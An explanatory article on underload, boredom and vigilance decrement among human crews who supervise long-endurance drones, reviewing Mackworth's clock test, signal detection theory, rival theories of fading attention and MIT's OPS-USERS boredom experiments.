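# Underload, boredom and vigilance decrement in long-endurance drone monitoring

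## What are underload, boredom and vigilance decrement in drone work?

Long-endurance drones are uncrewed aircraft that can stay up for a day or more, supervised by people on the ground. Automation does most of the flying. The crew watches video and instrument readings, often for hours in which nothing happens, but has to act quickly if, for example, a man leaves a house, an engine loses oil pressure or the satellite link drops. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use three terms to describe the difficulties of this job. *Underload* is a demand so low that performance or readiness suffers. *Boredom* is the dissatisfied wish for something more engaging to do. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detections, or the rise in response times, as a watch goes on. The three often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

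### A shift in the ground control station

The MQ-9 Reaper is the US Air Force's main armed drone. The service retired the smaller MQ-1 Predator in 2018. The Air Force calls both remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) because a crew flies them from a ground control station. According to the U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, the aircraft mainly collects intelligence and secondarily attacks targets. The basic crew is a pilot, an officer who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator who works the cameras and guides the weapons.

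That crew is usually on another continent. A separate team near the operating area handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The Air Force counts this work in "combat lines", each a near-continuous 24-hour presence over one region. It flew 33 lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Military Personnel* (2020).

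A Reaper can fly for 27 hours, or 34 in its extended-range version (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *MQ-9 Reaper*), so crews work in shifts. MIT News (2012) reported shifts of up to 12 hours for Predator operators, while *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, a US Army study (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), describes eight-hour shifts as common. A 27-hour flight therefore outlasts three eight-hour shifts, and each crew may watch the same road as the crew before it.

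During those hours, the crew mostly watches. The pilot monitors the state of the aircraft and stays ready for malfunctions, while the sensor operator keeps the camera on the subject of the mission. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, gave MIT News the example of parking a drone over a house and waiting for someone to come in or out. A wait like that can take up much of a shift. The crew also can't feel vibrations or changes in the aircraft's attitude from the control station, so they have to detect on a screen a fault that a pilot on board might feel through the seat.

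Engineers call this kind of work *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in occasionally. In 1970, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described the shift from active to supervisory control. The US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the monitoring of hospital patients among the jobs in which watchfulness matters. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as a control system becomes more advanced. A drone pilot who has had nothing to do for five hours must still be ready to step in during the sixth.

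### Seven terms, one quiet shift

Suppose a crew keeps a drone circling a house for eight hours. Three times an hour, the software prompts the pilot to approve a small route change, which takes two minutes each time. This invented example helps distinguish several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

*Task load* is the demand that the job places on the operator, here three requests an hour. It is a countable property of the job, but researchers use "low" for very different rates. In the study by Kelley and colleagues, "low" meant four events a minute, or 240 an hour. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) tested low task loads that required an input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, or two to six an hour. The two studies counted different kinds of event, but the 40- to 120-fold difference still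 matters when someone cites both as evidence about quiet missions.

*Workload* is the mental effort that the operator exerts or experiences in meeting the task load. The sensor operator watching the house hardly presses a key, yet may find it exhausting to keep looking at a closed door. Workload can therefore be high even when task load is low. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire whose name confusingly refers to task load.

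*Utilization* is the share of available time that an operator spends acting on the system. The pilot's three approvals take six minutes of every hour, so utilization is 10%. The measure leaves out time spent only watching, so it would still be 10% whether the pilot studied the instruments or read a novel for the other 54 minutes.

*Underload* is a low task load that harms an operator's performance or readiness. For example, if the oil pressure falls in the sixth hour of a shift, after a long spell without a decision, a pilot may take a minute to open the right checklist, when it would have taken ten seconds in the first hour. Kelley and colleagues define underload more narrowly, by its supposed mechanism: low task load leaves the operator with fewer mental resources for a sudden rise in demand. The broader definition is safer because it leaves the mechanism open. Under this definition, anyone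 who calls a quiet shift underload has to show that it harmed performance or readiness.

*Boredom* comes in two forms, which researchers measure separately. Task-related boredom is a response to a particular job. A pilot who enjoys a busy mission, for example, may be bored by the fifth hour of watching a house. Boredom proneness is a person's general tendency to be bored in any setting, and psychologists measure it by questionnaire. Neither form is the same as poor performance, since a bored pilot may still notice falling oil pressure in time.

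*Fatigue* also covers two different conditions. A sensor operator who slept four hours before a night shift has ordinary fatigue, and the obvious remedy is a good night's sleep. *Passive fatigue* is tiredness and withdrawal from a task brought on by monotony and low demand. It can affect an operator who slept well and has done almost nothing since arriving, so more sleep is not an obvious remedy.

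*Vigilance* is sustained readiness to detect and respond to rare, unpredictable signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from arousal, the bodily state of being awake and reactive, and from alertness, a general psychological readiness to respond. Unlike arousal and alertness, vigilance is directed at particular signals. A sensor operator who is answering messages on a phone may be wide awake and quick to reply, but not vigilant for activity at the door of the house being monitored. The paper reserves "sustained attention" for more intensive processing, comparing vigilance to driving on an empty highway and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Many other researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

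A related term, *complacency*, has more to do with monitoring the automation than with watching the scene. It means checking automation less than its reliability warrants, as when a pilot stops comparing the software's fuel estimate with the gauge because the estimate has been right for months. Rare checks alone do not prove complacency, because how often the pilot should check depends on how often the software is wrong.

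### Mackworth's clock

The systematic study of vigilance began with British radar observers in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for the small blips that marked German submarines. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force.

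Mackworth's laboratory version of the radar screen was the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements, and the observer had to report each skip. The skips were easy to see, but it was hard to keep looking for them.

In experiments Mackworth published in 1948, observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, has been a standard finding ever since. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A mid-session telephone message urging the observer to try harder also restored it, but only for a time. Telling observers to expect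 more signals during a "danger" period made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the benefit of the telephone call to the interruption rather than the encouragement.

Drone crews are underloaded in a way that Mackworth's observers were not. The observers had 3,600 pointer movements an hour to inspect and 36 skips to find, whereas a crew watching a house may wait all day for one person to open one door. Researchers disputed for decades whether the decrement carries over to slower and more complicated work. Early experiments on tasks resembling air traffic control found no decrement, but later ones found one. Researchers still disagree about what explains it.

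### Missing a signal or declining to report it

When detections fall, the observer may have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or may want more evidence before reporting a target. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that every scene gives the observer some amount of evidence that a target is present. Scenes with a target give more evidence on average than empty scenes, but the amount varies in both, and the ranges overlap. The observer reports a target whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

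One can calculate d′ from two observable rates. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty scenes that the observer reports as targets. If both kinds of scene follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a standard bell curve.

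A hypothetical sensor operator searches video for trucks hidden under trees. In the first hour, the operator reports 90% of the trucks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty scenes, so d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. In the fourth hour, the operator reports only 75% of the trucks. Explaining this drop requires the false alarm rate for that hour too.

| Period | Hits | False alarms | d′ | What changed |
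|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | – |
| Fourth hour, case A | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | The operator separates trucks from trees less well |
| Fourth hour, case B | 75% | about 1.2% | 2.93 | The operator has only become more cautious |
| Fourth hour, case C | 75% | about 4.2% | 2.41 | The operator looks away for a sixth of the time |

In case B, a commander could recover the lost detections by telling operators to report doubtful sightings, though false alarms would also increase. That instruction would not restore what the operator has lost in case A. In case C, the formula shows an apparent loss of sensitivity because looking away cuts hits and false alarms by the same proportion. While looking at the screen, the operator is exactly as good as in the first hour. This is a serious possibility for drone crews, who have many reasons to look away.

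Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how much of the decrement comes from growing caution and how much from lost sensitivity. According to an older generalisation, which Klein and Feltmate trace through the literature, caution accounts for most of the decrement when events come slowly, and sensitivity suffers more as events speed up. A large meta-analysis in 1995 found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. Critics then pointed out that many observers make so few false alarms that their false-alarm rate has little room to fall, so an observer who merely grows more cautious will appear less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen, and that lapses of attention can have the same effect, but they reject the conclusion that sensitivity never declines. In the table, cases A and B differ by about four false alarms over 100 empty scenes, which is too small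 a difference to support firm conclusions in most drone experiments.

### The promise of the fresh crew

Military planners had a reason to think that none of this need matter, because a crew on the ground can be replaced mid-flight. The US Department of Defense wrote in its *UAS Roadmap 2005*, a 25-year plan for unmanned aircraft: "Crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance". It reasoned that crews could change over on a cycle that suited human performance and attention. An Air Force officer likewise wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* that a ground station "can always have a fresh crew".

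The roadmap's statement is correct about aircraft, since a Reaper's flight no longer has to end when its pilot tires. As a claim about people, it assumes that somebody knows the best length of a watch, that squadrons have enough crews to keep to it, and that each new crew is rested. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, an Air Force study of Predator crews by Tvaryanas, Thompson and colleagues (2006), quoted the roadmap's sentence and contrasted it with a literature review that had found too little research to establish duty limits for drone operators. Results from Mackworth's clock test would suggest watches of about half an hour, or 54 watches in a 27-hour flight, but the crews in the reports above worked for eight to twelve hours.

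### In the loop and on the loop

The harm a lapse of attention can do depends on what the machine does in the meantime. With a *human in the loop*, the machine needs a person's approval before it acts. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself unless a supervising person intervenes. A Reaper crew works in both ways. The autopilot holds its course over the house unless the pilot overrides it, but the crew must fire any missile.

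If the crew's attention wanders while a weapon needs their approval to launch, nothing launches, and the likely result is a missed target or late help for troops on the ground. However, people can also approve a launch without having looked properly. If the weapon attacks unless someone stops it, the same lapse lets a mistaken attack go ahead. The supervisor on the loop has to notice a rare error by a machine that is usually right, in time to stop the attack, possibly after hours of watching it make none.

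## Why does attention fade when little happens?

Watching a closed door is easy for a minute but hard for six hours, even though the task never changes. Some psychologists think the brain gets too little stimulation to work well when little happens. Others think that watching is hard work that exhausts people, and still others that observers remain fully able to concentrate but turn their attention to something else. The disagreement matters for planning drone crews' shifts, because an extra task should help an understimulated pilot but make an exhausted one perform worse.

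### Too little stimulation

One early explanation is that arousal falls. It draws heavily on the psychologist Donald Hebb, who argued in 1955 that varied stimulation helps keep the brain alert. A monotonous watch removes that variety, so arousal falls and the observer responds more weakly to a signal they would have noticed an hour earlier. Theorists usually add that too much arousal also harms performance, which peaks somewhere between drowsiness and agitation. If this explanation is right, long gaps between events should do the most damage, and harder work or an extra task should help. A rest should help if it wakes the observer up, so a brisk walk should work better than sitting in a dark room.

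Sleep loss worsens the decrement, as Hemmerich and colleagues report, and stimulants can reduce it. But longer gaps between events do not always harm performance. Klein and Feltmate redraw data published by Harry Jerison in 1970, which show that near the end of an 80-minute watch, observers detected a larger share of the targets when the stimuli came further apart.

Bodily measures of arousal, such as heart rate and skin conductance, also do not reliably track vigilance, so they are a poor guide to who will miss a signal. Martin (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, found that declining performance showed in the pupil's brief response to the task but not in its baseline size. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment that stimulated the vagus nerve through the ear. The stimulation affected the brain's noradrenaline system, which helps regulate arousal, but did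 not improve vigilance.

Part of the problem may be that vigilance has two components. Hemmerich and colleagues separate "arousal vigilance", the ability to keep reacting fast to something that always needs the same response, from "executive vigilance", the ability to pick out a rare signal from similar non-signals. A pilot needs arousal vigilance to silence an alarm and executive vigilance to notice that a fuel reading is slightly wrong. Low arousal better explains a slow response to the alarm than a failure to notice the reading.

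### Watching as hard work

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that monitoring is demanding because the observer has to keep judging whether each event is a signal, without a pause to recover. On their account, this uses up the observer's limited processing resources faster than the observer can replace them. Grier and colleagues (2003) likewise attributed missed signals to a decline in these resources rather than in arousal.

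People who do such tasks say they are hard. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley had volunteers spend 12 minutes watching for suspicious sets of numbers. Afterwards the volunteers rated their mental effort at 80 out of 100 on average, their psychological stress at 53 and their time pressure at only 23.

If depletion causes the decrement, performance should fall faster when events come quickly or are hard to judge. Rest should restore performance, and an extra task should reduce it further, especially if the task draws on the same abilities as monitoring. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the last two predictions. They asked 266 students to watch small ovals appear on a screen, one every 1.2 seconds, and to press a key when an oval was 25 mm from the centre instead of 20 mm. After two short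 blocks, one group rested for nearly two minutes with a countdown on the screen, another looked for the letter O among Ds and backward Ds, and a third carried on with the ovals. Then everyone did a final block of ovals.

| Activity in the interruption | Accuracy score before | Accuracy score after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Letter task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
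| More ovals | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

The accuracy score is A′, an alternative to d′ on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Rest gave the best results on both measures. A second experiment, with 521 students, added two memory tasks to the possible interruptions. Rest again gave the best results, and uninterrupted watching gave the worst.

Helton and Russell took this pattern as support for depletion, but rest would also help an observer who was only bored with the ovals. The letter task is more informative. Responses slowed less in the group that changed tasks than in the group that carried on, but accuracy fell by about the same amount in both, so novelty alone did not restore it. The first experiment lasted less than five minutes, with 50 events a minute, making it far shorter and busier than monitoring a drone as it circles a house.

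Other findings are harder to explain by depletion. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better with two tasks than with one, or when researchers made the task more varied or engaging. Offering a reward during a watch also improved performance, though only briefly. If the resource has run out, it is not obvious how performance can improve. Christie and Schrater suggested in 2015 that the brain holds a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, and draws on it when the task seems worth the effort. This would explain the brief recovery, but researchers have yet to show that glucose or glycogen causes the decrement.

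The bigger problem is defining "resources". Helton and Russell insist that the term means particular executive abilities, not general willpower. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) still calls depletion theory the most popular account of the effect, but criticizes it for providing "at best a qualitative and vague model".

### Capacity that shrinks in quiet conditions

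In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed *malleable attentional resources theory*, in which capacity adjusts to the demands of the job, rather than being used up by work as depletion theorists think. Capacity therefore shrinks when there is little to do. Young and Birrell explain in *Task pre-loading* that a sudden rise in demand can then exceed the operator's capacity, even if the operator would ordinarily have coped. This gives engineers a reason to be cautious about automation. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton argue that reducing mental workload is not necessarily good, particularly where the operator was already managing.

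Suppose an engine fails after a pilot has had almost nothing to do for six hours. If work uses up attentional capacity, the pilot ought to have plenty left for the emergency. If capacity shrinks when demand is low, the pilot has less than usual, and a moderate amount of earlier work would have been good preparation. The comparison is more complicated if the pilot spent those six hours studying the instruments intently, because then the pilot was not really idle.

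The theory is difficult to test because an observer can't easily tell shrunken capacity from inattention. A pilot who fumbles a checklist may have less capacity than usual or may have been thinking about something else. The simplest version of the theory is also hard to reconcile with Helton and Russell's resting students, who improved after two minutes with nothing to do, although two minutes may be too short for capacity to shrink.

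Passive fatigue, a term from Desmond and Hancock's work in 2001, is a similar idea. They contrasted it with the active fatigue that follows sustained exertion. A pilot with passive fatigue has been sitting all day, so a change of activity should help more than rest. Moderate demands should also be safer than very low or very high ones. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment, from 2022, in which performance declined under both low and high mental load but held steady at an intermediate level. A later experiment by some of the same researchers did not reproduce the effect. Passive fatigue may describe the state underloaded people end up in rather than explain it. Low arousal or a gradual decision to stop trying could produce that state.

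### Attention that goes elsewhere

Other theories start from the idea that observers keep their full capacity. In the late 1990s Ian Robertson and colleagues argued that monotony lets people slip into doing a task mindlessly. In their test, participants see a series of digits and press a key for every digit except one, say 3. After a run of presses, it is easy to press for the 3 as well. People who made more of these errors also reported more slips of attention in everyday life. Klein and Feltmate note that critics have since objected that the digits are too easy to tell apart for a good vigilance test and that the errors reflect a readiness to press. The task also requires constant action, unlike drone monitoring, which is mostly waiting.

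Thomson, Besner and Smilek developed the idea further in 2015 with their *resource-control* account. They assumed that mental resources stay constant through a watch and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping it on the task takes *executive control*, the ability to direct one's thoughts toward a goal, which weakens with time. A sensor operator therefore has as much capacity in the fifth hour as in the first, but more of it goes to unrelated thoughts, such as weekend plans. This can explain why performance suffers both on boring tasks, which do little to hold attention, and on difficult ones, which leave little capacity to spare.

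People report more off-task thought as a watch goes on, but evidence that control itself weakens is more limited. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which declines in control and detection were weakly correlated, but another study found no decline in control over time. They also say the account explains only in abstract terms why control should weaken when the resources behind it do not.

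The *opportunity-cost* model, which Robert Kurzban and colleagues published in 2013, explains fading attention in terms of motivation. It proposes that people continually weigh, often unconsciously, the benefit of continuing a task against the value of what they could be doing instead. If nothing has come out of the house for five hours, another minute of watching the door seems worth very little, and talking to the pilot seems worth more. The model implies that pay, high stakes or interesting events should sustain attention, and that a phone within reach should weaken it.

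Observers do better when they control the pace of a task. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people reading mammograms for signs of cancer did not become less sensitive over time. The high stakes may explain this, though mammogram readers also differ from laboratory volunteers in training and many other ways. Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues counter that similar failures occur in automated driving and military surveillance. These cases show that the decrement is real outside the laboratory, but they don't refute Hancock's explanation, because crews in those settings don't choose whether to keep watch either.

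The model's weakness is that researchers can take any lapse as proof that something else was worth more, unless they measure the value of the alternatives beforehand.

### What the accounts predict

Few of these theorists spelled out every prediction, so some entries below are inferences from the mechanism.

| Account | Faster events | Harder task | Rest | Extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | Help, up to a point | Helps, up to a point | Helps if it is stimulating | Helps |
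| Resource depletion | Harm | Harms | Helps | Harms, most if it uses the same abilities |
| Malleable capacity | Help, up to a point | Helps, up to a point | Does not help | Helps if it comes before the surge |
| Resource control | Unclear | Harms once the mind has drifted | Helps if control recovers | Helps if it holds attention |
| Opportunity cost | Help if they seem worthwhile | Harms unless it is more rewarding | Helps if it satisfies the wish to do something else | Depends on its value and on whether it competes |
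| Passive fatigue | Help, up to a point | Helps if it calls for action | Helps less than a change of activity | Helps, up to a point |

In laboratory experiments, faster events often bring steeper declines, which seems to support depletion. But the "slow" rate in one influential experiment, which Raja Parasuraman published in 1979, was 15 events a minute. Slowing a task from 30 events a minute to 15 may relieve the observer, but when events come only once every half hour, as in the quietest drone simulation by Cummings and colleagues, the observer may have no reason to look.

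Even within one crew, the event rate depends on the job. A sensor operator searching a crowded market has new people to inspect every second and could plausibly run short of attentional resources. The pilot in the next seat is waiting for a warning light, so low arousal or a wandering mind is a more natural explanation for fading attention.

### Unable to see, unwilling to report, or not looking

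The theories also differ on whether a miss late in a watch comes from lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or a moment of not attending at all. Depletion should lower sensitivity because less processing goes into each judgment, and Gyles and colleagues expect the same from resource control for the same reason. An operator whose attention leaves the task completely should instead have a *lapse*, in which the response is unrelated to what is on the screen.

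The argument began in 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious, but Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that they became less sensitive. That same year, Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested asking whether the observer had decided to look at the display at all. Most researchers spent the following decades on changes in caution and sensitivity.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Angus Craig proposed that observers grow more cautious because they start out expecting too many signals, report too many, and gradually bring the number of their reports into line with the number of real signals. He found strong support for this in 30 published studies. These observers are learning correctly that signals are rare, but a crew that has learned this well will also be inclined to dismiss a faint sign of the one event that matters.

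Sensitivity seemed to decline only under certain conditions. In Parasuraman's 1979 experiment, some listeners had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, while others had to notice when a repeated tone became slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with the usual one from memory. Sensitivity fell only in the task that relied on memory, and only at the fast rate of 30 tones a minute. However, a 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found a substantial average decline in sensitivity across 138 experimental conditions, with an average effect size of 0.73.

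Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this conclusion in 2016. Their volunteers had to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which people rarely mistake for four-legged animals. For another group, some of the other words were lures naming creatures without four legs, and these drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to the targets and the lures, they found that volunteers grew more cautious but lost no sensitivity, though a loss appeared when they lumped all the non-targets together. Critics replied in 2017 that the three had overlooked much of the earlier research. One experiment with animal words also cannot overturn results from tasks that depend on fine visual or auditory judgments.

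A newer method can separate lapses from the other two failures. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often observers reported it at each strength, which produces an S-shaped curve. If observers become more cautious, the curve shifts sideways, because they need a stronger signal before they respond. If they become less sensitive, the curve gets flatter. If they lapse, the top of the curve drops, because they miss even signals that anyone paying attention would notice. McCarley and Yamani compared the beginning and end of a watch in 99 young adults and found all three changes.

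Later studies have weakened the case that sensitivity declines. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people. They found more caution and more lapses, but no good evidence that sensitivity fell. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reached a similar conclusion using pairs of small visual probes. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* found a clear decline in detection and attributed it to caution, lapses and a change in how people guessed when they were not attending.

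The number-watching experiment by Gyles and colleagues is a still more direct problem for depletion. Every 1.5 seconds the volunteers saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set came from normal network traffic, averaging 490, or from an attack, averaging 510. The researchers fitted a model in which a person either attends and estimates the average, with some error, or lapses and guesses:

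P(yes) = (1 − λ) × Φ((R − c)/τ) + λ × g.

R is the true average of the four numbers, c is the person's cut-off and τ is the size of the error in the person's estimate. λ is the lapse rate, and g is the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse. Φ converts a distance from the cut-off, measured in units of τ, into a probability.

Between the first and last four minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%. The chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. The cut-off did not change, perhaps because "above 500" is an easy rule to remember. The error in people's estimates fell from 8.7 to 8.0, so they became slightly more accurate when they were paying attention. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the detection rate hardly changed.

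That result fits poorly with a theory that predicts each judgment will get worse, but the test was mild, with an attack on one screen in five, or about every 7.5 seconds. Gyles and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 experiment in which no more than 2% of events were signals and detections fell by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Rarity may therefore matter a great deal, and drone crews watch for events far rarer than those in either experiment.

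On present evidence, growing caution and lapses are common causes of the decrement, while a true loss of sensitivity probably occurs only when judgments must be fast or are demanding. Klein and Feltmate want researchers to repeat the older comparisons between kinds of task, using methods that distinguish lapses from a loss of sensitivity. They doubt that any single theory will explain everything, and think each is partly right. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object to attributing every late miss to "attention", since the word can cover several different behaviours. A lapse rate is inferred from a pattern of responses, so it cannot show whether an observer has looked away or is staring at the screen and thinking about something else.

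### What boredom has to do with it

Boredom seems the obvious reason attention fades. In the underload theories that Hemmerich and colleagues review, monotony bores observers, who gradually withdraw from the task. If these theories are right, a more interesting job should keep people watching.

Wandering attention could also cause boredom, because someone whose thoughts keep drifting from the screen never becomes absorbed in what is on it. If so, livelier surroundings might relieve the boredom without improving detection, and the added distractions could even make detection worse.

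A third possibility, based on the opportunity-cost model, is that boredom is how people experience the judgment that their time would be better spent elsewhere. The same quiet hour should then be more boring with a phone on the desk than without one. Boredom would still help pull attention away, but reducing it would mean making the watch more worthwhile or the alternatives less tempting.

Asking people at the end of a shift whether they were bored cannot distinguish between the three explanations. If boredom and off-task thought both rise over four hours, all three fit. A better experiment would measure both at short intervals to see which rises first, or would vary what else people could do during the watch while keeping the monitoring task the same.

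Bored people may also be working hard. The volunteers who rated their effort at 80 out of 100 were sitting still and reading numbers, and part of that effort may have gone into staying with a task they wanted to leave. A supervisor who sees a crew sitting still therefore cannot tell whether they have stopped trying or are trying as hard as they can. Taking away their phones would remove one temptation, but they could still daydream.

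## What do people do during four quiet hours of drone supervision?

In an experiment at MIT, volunteers supervised simulated drones for four hours with very little to do and their phones within reach. They spent almost half that time paying no attention to the screen. Hart reported the experiment in a 2010 thesis, and *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* brought it to a wider audience in 2013. It became better known for finding that one of the best scorers was distracted for much of the session. The experiment did not test whether distraction makes drone operators better at their job, and its data give little reason to believe that it does, although news reports drew that conclusion.

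The two publications almost certainly describe the same volunteers. In a 2012 follow-up, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues credit Hart with noticing that the second-best performer switched attention in cycles. The follow-up shares two researchers with the 2013 paper, which presents the same observation as its own unexpected finding. The averages also agree, with participants distracted about 44% of the time in Hart's data and "almost half" of the time in the 2013 paper. The two publications should therefore count as one experiment, not as a result and its replication.

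### Between eight and 24 prompts

The volunteers used a simulator called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance). It simulates a future job in which one person runs several vehicles at once.

In OPS-USERS, the operator marks places on a map to search, and the software controls the vehicles' altitude, heading and speed. Planning algorithms divide the work among the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, so the operator occasionally has to help.

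Each volunteer used four drones to search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. When a drone found a target, the volunteer labelled it hostile or friendly according to a colour code. If it was hostile, the volunteer ordered a drone to fire and earned points. The labelling took little skill, so the difficulty was mostly in staying attentive enough to do it when a target appeared.

The researchers' three task loads required one input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, for a total of 24, 12 or eight in four hours. Between inputs, people could check their phones, read or get up for a snack. The rules in the follow-up by Mkrtchyan and colleagues were just as relaxed. Three people sat in the same room, each with a separate simulation and a second monitor for personal use. They could talk, eat and use laptops, but not make phone calls.

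Mkrtchyan and colleagues gave operators one score for finding targets and another for destroying hostile ones, and both rewarded speed as well as the number of targets. These scores measure how well someone carried out the mission, not their sensitivity, so a good total cannot show that an operator's vigilance held up. An operator who found targets late but destroyed them promptly could get the same total as one who found them promptly but destroyed them late.

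### Where people looked

The researchers filmed every session and sorted people's behavior into three states of attention. In the follow-up's definitions, *directed* attention meant only watching or using the interface. *Divided* attention meant watching it while doing something else, such as eating. *Distracted* attention meant not attending to the interface at all. Coders used this label when someone was in no position to see it, for example after turning round in the chair or while working on a laptop.

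The figures below for Hart's experiment come from Mkrtchyan and colleagues. The average for divided attention is what remains after subtracting the other two averages.

| Participant | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the group | 34% | about 22% | 44% |
| Top performer | – | – | 10% |
| Second-best performer | 37% | 18% | 45% |

The average participant therefore spent about an hour and 45 minutes of the session not looking at the mission, and less than an hour and a half looking only at it. Distraction varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the values roughly followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the group were distracted for between about one and two and a half hours.

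The average also depends on who takes part. The nine MIT students in the follow-up used the same simulator for just as long but were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% for Hart's volunteers. The 44% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a squadron's own crews.

Video also cannot show what people are thinking about. A volunteer who stared at the map while planning dinner would have counted as directed, and one who faced away but listened for a prompt would have counted as distracted. The 34% is therefore best read as the share of time people spent looking only at the interface, and they may have spent more or less time than that thinking about the mission.

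Directed attention fell over the four hours. Gao's *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* (2016) presents a computer model in which attention declines when task load is low. Data from an experiment on searching for targets with unmanned vehicles supported the model. But a model can reproduce a decline without identifying its cause, because boredom, falling arousal and growing confidence that nothing urgent would happen could all produce the same decline.

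The change in response times is less clear, because one sentence in the 2013 paper's abstract is awkwardly worded. Cummings and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased across the 4 h, as did participants' ability to maintain directed attention". Taken literally, this means that people responded faster as they paid less attention. That is quite possible, since they had just learned the interface and had four hours to practise. But "as did" links the change to a decline, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that responses got worse. The literal reading is safer, and it doesn't support the claim that operators slowed down, although practice could have hidden some slowing.

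### Work that the mission did not require

According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, the simulation needed human input only 5% of the time, or about 12 minutes in four hours, but most people were active for 11% of the time, or about 26 minutes. In the follow-up, the required tasks would have taken 2.1% of the time, but participants were active for 14.6%.

Researchers and reporters took the extra work, such as changing a search area, as a sign that people wanted more to do to keep boredom away. They may be right, but finding targets also improved the score, so a volunteer who kept redrawing the search area may have been trying to win. In the follow-up, the top scorer received a $250 gift card. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would have to check whether people kept adjusting the search when it could no longer help them find anything.

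Whatever the motive, the extra work complicates the comparison between task loads. The researchers controlled how often the system prompted volunteers, but not how often volunteers chose to act. A restless volunteer with a prompt every 30 minutes could have been busier than a relaxed one with a prompt every 10 minutes. Experimenters who want to study underload may have to stop participants from making work for themselves, which would make the task less like jobs that give people some freedom.

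Even with the extra work, people spent most of their attentive time just watching. Their attention was directed or divided for about 56% of the session, but they were active for 11%, roughly a fifth of their attentive time. A Reaper crew circling a house has fewer ways to keep busy, since the sensor operator cannot stop watching it to search the next village.

### The operator who kept coming back

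The top performer was a woman who paid more attention to the simulation than anyone else. Cummings told MIT News that she was the sort of person "we'd like to clone" for boring work. The second-best performer, a man, scored only 1% less, though he repeatedly left the simulation and came back to it. Cummings and colleagues wrote that he paid "just enough attention to assist the automation when needed".

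The publications differ on how much of the session he missed. Mkrtchyan and colleagues give 45%, or 108 minutes, while the 2013 paper's abstract gives almost one-third, which would be a little under 80 minutes. MIT News likewise reported that the next-best performers were distracted 30% of the time.

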